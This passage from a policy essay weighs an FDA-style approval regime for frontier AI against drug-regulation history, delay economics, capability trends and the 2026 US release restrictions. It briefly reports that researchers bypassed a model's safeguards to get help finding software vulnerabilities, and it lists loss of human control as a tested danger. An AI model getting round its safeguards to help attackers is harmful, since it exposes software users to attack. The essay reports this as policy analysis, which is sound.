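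Critics point out that Kelsey used powers the FDA already had before 1962. An article in the Cato Institute's *Regulation* magazine (2024) quotes two drug researchers who doubt that even the tests required after 1962 would have detected thalidomide's danger, because laboratories rarely used the right strain of rodent. If so, Kelsey's delay protected Americans because it gave evidence of harm time to appear in other countries. An AI agency could not count on such evidence if American companies released their models first in the United States.

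### What happened when reviews became faster

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the agency had to decide on most applications within about six to ten months. This made approval faster without removing the FDA's veto, so it is a useful test of the effects of delay.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster review produced gains of $14–31 billion for patients and companies, equivalent to 140,000–310,000 years of life. As an upper limit on the harm, they counted all deaths from drugs submitted under the faster system and later withdrawn for safety reasons, which came to about 56,000 years of life lost. A summary by Philipson and Sun puts the cost of reduced safety at no more than $5.6–16.6 billion.

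The estimate of harm is much too low if a later study of the painkiller Vioxx is right. Philipson and colleagues counted 1,349 deaths from Vioxx using reports that doctors, patients and companies had sent to the FDA, but most side effects go unreported. In 2005 David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues compared Californian patients who took Vioxx with patients who took similar painkillers. They estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease nationwide, 44 percent of them fatal. Even the low figure implies nearly 39,000 deaths. At the 16 years of life per death that Philipson and colleagues assumed, the deaths from Vioxx alone add up to over 600,000 lost years of life, about twice the largest gain they found from faster review. A slower FDA might have approved Vioxx anyway, so it would be wrong to blame the deadlines for the whole loss. But the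 harm from a single bad approval can be large enough to reverse the result of the calculation.

Deadlines may also lead to worse decisions. Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, studied this with Zucker and Avorn in 2008. Drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline were about five times as likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons as drugs it approved at other times. Few drugs were withdrawn, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 28. FDA staff also disputed some of the data.

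The drug lag largely disappeared. Downing and colleagues (2012) compared the FDA with its European and Canadian counterparts for drugs approved between 2001 and 2010. The FDA's first review took a median of 303 days, compared with 366 in Europe and 352 in Canada. Of the drugs approved in both the United States and Europe, 64 percent were approved first in the United States. The FDA reported that it was the first regulator in the world to approve about two-thirds of its new drugs in 2024.

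Critics still find delays. In *China approved this lung cancer drug. The FDA is making Americans wait* (2026), Singer argues that patients whose cancer is growing again should be free to take the risk. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026), Ross Marchand notes that the FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025, four fewer than the year before, although companies were testing many more than before the pandemic. A drop of four in one year is weak evidence of delay, and most drugs in testing aren't waiting for an FDA decision. The record since 1992 suggests that money and deadlines can remove much of an agency's delay, at some risk to safety.

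### Years of testing and months of review

Thierer and Chilson note that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to approval. Companies spend most of that time on research and testing. For drugs approved between 1996 and 1998, companies spent an average of 5.9 years between applying to test a drug in people and applying to sell it. The FDA's review took another 1.4 years.

The agency is still partly responsible for the longer period because it decides what evidence to accept. Kazman reports that total development time rose from between four and six years in the early 1960s to about ten by the 1980s. He accepts that companies would do much of this testing without the FDA, though nobody knows exactly how much.

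Once the FDA has approved a drug for one use, doctors may prescribe it "off-label" for others that the agency has never assessed. For example, the FDA approved the antibiotic amoxicillin for respiratory infections, but doctors also use it to treat stomach ulcers. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* argues that off-label prescribing works well, and cites a finding that a standard reference book listed new uses an average of 2.5 years before the FDA recognised them.

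Doctors can also misjudge off-label uses. Hawkes (2013), in *Use of β blockers during surgery may have caused 10 000 deaths*, reports on a guideline followed in Britain that recommended the drugs to protect patients' hearts during surgery on other parts of the body. The guideline relied heavily on a trial by a researcher whose work was later discredited. Off-label use also depends on the safety tests the drug passed for its original use. The closest equivalent in AI would be an agency that tested a model for a few catastrophic dangers and left others to judge its particular uses.

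### When a delay is worth its cost

A simple rule captures the trade-off. Delay is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* × *s* > *b* × *m*

where *p* is the probability that the product would cause serious harm, *H* is the size of that harm, *s* is the share of it that review would prevent, *b* is the benefit lost for each month of delay and *m* is the number of months. The share *s* should include only harm that the developer's own tests and later recalls would have missed. The benefit *b* is the new product's advantage over what people already have.

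The table applies the rule to two imaginary AI models. All the numbers are invented.

| | Ordinary harm, such as fraud | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of serious harm | 10% | 0.1% |
| Size of the harm | $500 million | $5 trillion |
| Share that review prevents | 40% | 20% |
| **Expected harm prevented** | **$20 million** | **$1 billion** |
| Benefit lost per month | $100 million | $100 million |
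| Length of delay | 6 months | 6 months |
| **Benefit lost** | **$600 million** | **$600 million** |

For the ordinary harm, a six-month delay costs 30 times as much as it saves, and even a one-month review would cost more than it saves. For the catastrophe, the delay is worthwhile, although the harm is much less likely and the review catches less of it. But this second result depends heavily on the probability of the catastrophe. If it were 0.01 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the review would prevent only $100 million of expected harm and would no longer justify the delay. No one can currently measure that probability for a frontier model, so people who agree on the rule can still disagree about whether the delay is worthwhile.

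The rule also leaves out products that companies never develop because approval would cost too much, which was Peltzman's concern. It leaves out a benefit of review too, which is the extra care that companies take because they expect one.

The right standard of proof varies with the stakes in medicine too. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated how strict drug trials should be to minimise the total harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. The usual standard allows a 2.5 percent chance that an ineffective drug will pass. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and has few good treatments, the best figure was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent. By this measure, the usual standard was much too strict for pancreatic cancer drugs and slightly too lax for prostate cancer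 drugs. An AI agency that applied the same test to every model would probably make the same mistake.

### What carries over from drugs to AI

The most important difference between drugs and AI is who gets hurt. A drug's side effects fall mostly on the patients who take it, which is why many critics of the FDA want the agency to inform patients instead of deciding for them. Gieringer would let people buy any drug with suitable warnings, and Kazman would let doctors prescribe unapproved drugs that were clearly labelled. Neither proposal works for an AI model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers, because the hospital's patients never agreed to the risk. The AI Now Institute makes a similar distinction between the users of an AI system, such as employers, and the people they use it on. This difference is a reason to require approval for AI, at least for dangers to third parties.

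The benefits of AI also spread more widely than those of a drug, which favours the critics. Delaying a heart drug harms people with heart disease, but Thierer and Chilson argue that delaying a frontier model could slow progress throughout the economy, including the search for new drugs. COVID vaccines are a partial precedent. *Peltzman Revisited*, an economics paper that updates Peltzman's work, finds that their accelerated approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits because the vaccines helped the economy as well as people's health. The FDA still required large trials before authorising them, so the example supports faster review more than no review.

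How much people would lose from a delayed AI model depends on what they could use in the meantime. A patient whose disease has no existing treatment may have no alternative to a new drug, whereas most users of a delayed model could keep using the previous one. The loss from each month of delay might therefore be modest for most tasks, but it would be much larger if the new model could do something valuable that no earlier model could, such as finding flaws in software before attackers did.

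Finally, a disaster can also cause long delays. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* argues that accidents such as Chernobyl led regulators to regulate nuclear power too strictly, which limited the supply of clean energy. If a released model caused a comparable accident, Congress might respond with something much harsher than a six-month review. Critics who worry about lost innovation therefore have a reason to want the worst accidents prevented, though not necessarily by a licensing agency.

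## Review speed, barriers to entry and the 2026 release restrictions

A year's delay may leave an AI model out of date by the time it goes on sale, while a drug delayed that long is usually still useful, and doctors may prescribe it for decades. In *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, Thierer and Chilson write that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models "come and go" in 10 to 15 months.

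### How long a review could take

One of these figures is the time it takes to develop a drug, and the other is the time a finished model stays current. It makes more sense to compare the length of the regulator's review with the length of the product's life. The FDA's median review time for new drugs in the 2000s was about ten months, which is a small part of a drug's time on the market but at least two-thirds of the time an AI model stays current. A 90-day review would take up 20 to 30 percent of the model's life, and a 30-day review 7 to 10 percent. The critics are right that a review as long as the FDA's would be much too slow for AI, but their comparison doesn't rule out a month-long review.

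The regulator could also start its review before the lab finishes its own tests. OpenAI spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in its GPT-5.6 models before their launch in June 2026. An agency that worked alongside the lab during those weeks would add less delay than one that started afterwards.

A month's delay still matters when models improve this quickly. The research organisation METR measures progress by a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. At that rate, horizons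 grow by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) in *m* months. For each delay, the last column of the table shows the horizon the public would have instead of 27 hours if every lab released its models that much later.

| Length of review | Growth in time horizons during the review | Horizon of the best public model |
|---|---|---|
| No review | – | 27 hours |
| 30 days | 1.2-fold | 22 hours |
| 90 days | 1.8-fold | 15 hours |
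| 10 months | 7-fold | 4 hours |

The growth figures are more reliable than the time horizons in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. A 10 percent change would put the ten-month growth figure between 6-fold and 8.5-fold.

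Critics can use these numbers to argue that people now lose more from each month of delay than they used to, because the model they are waiting for is so much better than the one they have. Supporters can reply that an untested model is also more dangerous, because experience with its predecessor is a weaker guide to what it can do. A model that can work through a much longer task might also be able to carry out a much longer cyberattack. Time horizons can't settle this, since they measure neither benefit nor harm. They do suggest that good tests will take longer to build, because comparing a model with people on 27-hour tasks requires finding skilled people to do 27 hours of work.

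### Updates to an approved model

Even a fast agency could fall behind if it had to review every update. The FDA faced the same problem with medical software, so in December 2022 Congress allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they expect to make to a device and how they will test them. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

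A frontier lab could submit a similar plan covering bug fixes, stronger safeguards and some further training. It might promise to test each updated model for cyber skills and to seek a new review if the score passed an agreed limit. The lab could then release security fixes immediately. The approach suits medical software better, though, because the maker of a program that reads heart scans knows what an update is supposed to improve, whereas further training can give a language model abilities that nobody planned. An AI plan would therefore depend mostly on the quality of the tests run after each update.

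### Compliance costs and regulatory capture

Thierer and Chilson also argue that approval favours large companies, because they can hire lawyers and survive a delayed launch, while startups, universities and open-source developers can't. Suppose, for illustration, that approval costs every developer $20 million. A lab with a research budget of $2 billion would spend 1 percent of it on approval, but a startup with $40 million would spend half. The startup might give up, and the large lab would then have one less competitor, even if the agency had no intention of helping it.

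Critics see this pattern in medicine, where mainly large companies go through FDA approval. Small biotechnology firms invent many new drugs, but they often license them to a bigger company before the most expensive trials, so the example mostly supports the critics.

Regulatory capture is a further worry because established AI companies have asked for licensing. Altman endorsed it at the Senate hearing in May 2023, and Microsoft proposed licences for highly capable models the same month. Companies might do this to keep out competitors, because they fear the technology, or because they don't want to lose business to less careful rivals. A proposal's content, especially which companies it would cover, is better evidence of capture than who backs it.

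In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation modelled on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only because of these dangers, and the law would include protections against political favouritism.

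Amodei accepts some of the critics' points. He expects AI to produce more new drugs than the FDA can handle and wants the agency to move faster. He also writes, based on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary policy, that fixed safety requirements can go badly wrong. Requirements that turn out to matter very little may take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are left out. A company can correct such requirements much more easily than Congress can.

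The framework that Anthropic (2026) released with the essay addresses the objection about startups by covering only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The startup in the example would pay nothing. Most of the cost would fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors, so the proposal is unlikely to be an attempt to keep out small firms.

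The large labs could still shape the rules to suit themselves. They know the most about testing, and a lab that already runs the required tests would pay less to comply than one that doesn't. They might also pick lenient evaluators. Anthropic suggests preventing this by assigning highly rated evaluators at random in important cases and paying them from a common fund. A growing company would face the full cost as soon as it crossed the threshold, perhaps just when it was becoming a serious competitor.

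Anthropic's framework leaves open how the government would stop a release. Under one option, the agency could only sue over specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. This would give it much less power than the FDA, which can keep a drug off the market by withholding approval.

### Open-weight models and foreign competitors

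Exempting small developers creates a risk when they publish a model's weights. Anyone can copy an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and no agency can recall it. A review before release is therefore more valuable for these models than for models that a company runs on its own computers and can switch off. The review would also be harder to fund, since a developer that gives its model away may earn little from it. Anthropic's thresholds would not cover a small lab that published a dangerous model. A threshold based on capabilities could cover it, but would bring back the burden on startups and universities.

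Foreign developers are a problem for any American agency. It could forbid companies to sell an unapproved Chinese model in the United States, but it couldn't stop customers elsewhere from using one, and it would struggle to stop Americans from downloading published weights. How much this matters depends on the length of the review and the size of the American lead. If Chinese labs were six months behind, a one-month review would let American companies release comparable models first, while a ten-month review would put them four months behind. The American labs could keep developing better models during the review, but they would lose customers.

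### The government's restrictions in June 2026

Some of these questions became practical in summer 2026, when the US government began to control releases without a licensing law. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and design a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government would help choose. The order sets no limit on how long the public might wait after that.

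The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing. This assurance is narrow, because another clause preserves all the powers federal agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On the evening of June 12 the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter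 contained no details of the security concern.

A report by Amazon researchers prompted the shutdown. They had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If so, attackers could still get most of the same help elsewhere during the shutdown. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government did not publish its own evidence.

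The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so the intervention made the product less useful as well as delaying users' access to it.

In late June, before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to limit the model to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had made such a request of an American AI company before a release. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 gave access to about 20 companies. It described the arrangement as voluntary, but wrote in a blog post that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default".

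CAISI then tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch, which followed the next day. A White House official disputed this account, saying "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. But according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government.

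### Control without published standards

Both opponents and supporters of regulation have described these events as de facto licensing, in which the government controls releases as a licence would, although no law requires one. Thierer told Politico, in comments republished as the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), that the vetting was "not voluntary at all". He worried that officials could force companies they disliked to withdraw models at short notice. Dean Ball, who had earlier proposed regulating AI companies instead of models, wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission.

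Londoño (2026), at the Cato Institute, went further in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, judging the system worse than the FDA. He still considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed and a bad model for AI. But the FDA must give technical reasons tied to specific risks, and companies can challenge its decisions, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. Londoño wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and limits what regulators can do.

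The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is more open to giving the government a veto. In it, Adam Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and thinks Congress may need to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, but is alarmed by the secrecy. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but hadn't published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered. Conner warns that a president could use secret rules to give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other.

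There is no proof that politics drove the June decisions. Retaliation is a reasonable suspicion because Anthropic had been fighting the Defense Department in court for months. But OpenAI had no such dispute and still faced restrictions two weeks later, though it received a request before launch and Anthropic received an order after launch. Published standards would have let outsiders judge whether the two companies deserved different treatment. Without them, even a sound decision looks arbitrary, and other developers can't tell from it what would make their own models acceptable.

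The speed of the process complicates the critics' case. Fable was unavailable for 19 days and GPT-5.6 was restricted for 13, both less than the 30 days in the executive order. Government testers can evidently examine a frontier model within weeks when senior officials treat it as urgent. But these were only two cases, and the government didn't have to publish its reasons or defend them in court. An agency that gave companies those protections would probably take longer. The fair procedures that some critics of the June restrictions want could therefore slow review.

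The failures in this episode are good evidence against letting officials improvise, but only weak evidence against licensing under clear rules. An approval agency created by Congress could operate with published tests, a deadline and a duty to explain refusals, none of which existed in June. Export controls were also a crude tool, because a rule about foreigners cut off Americans too.

A new law also would not automatically end improvisation. If Congress created an approval agency and left export controls unchanged, the Commerce Department could still pull a model that the agency had approved. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and court review to apply to every restriction on a model, whichever legal power the government uses.
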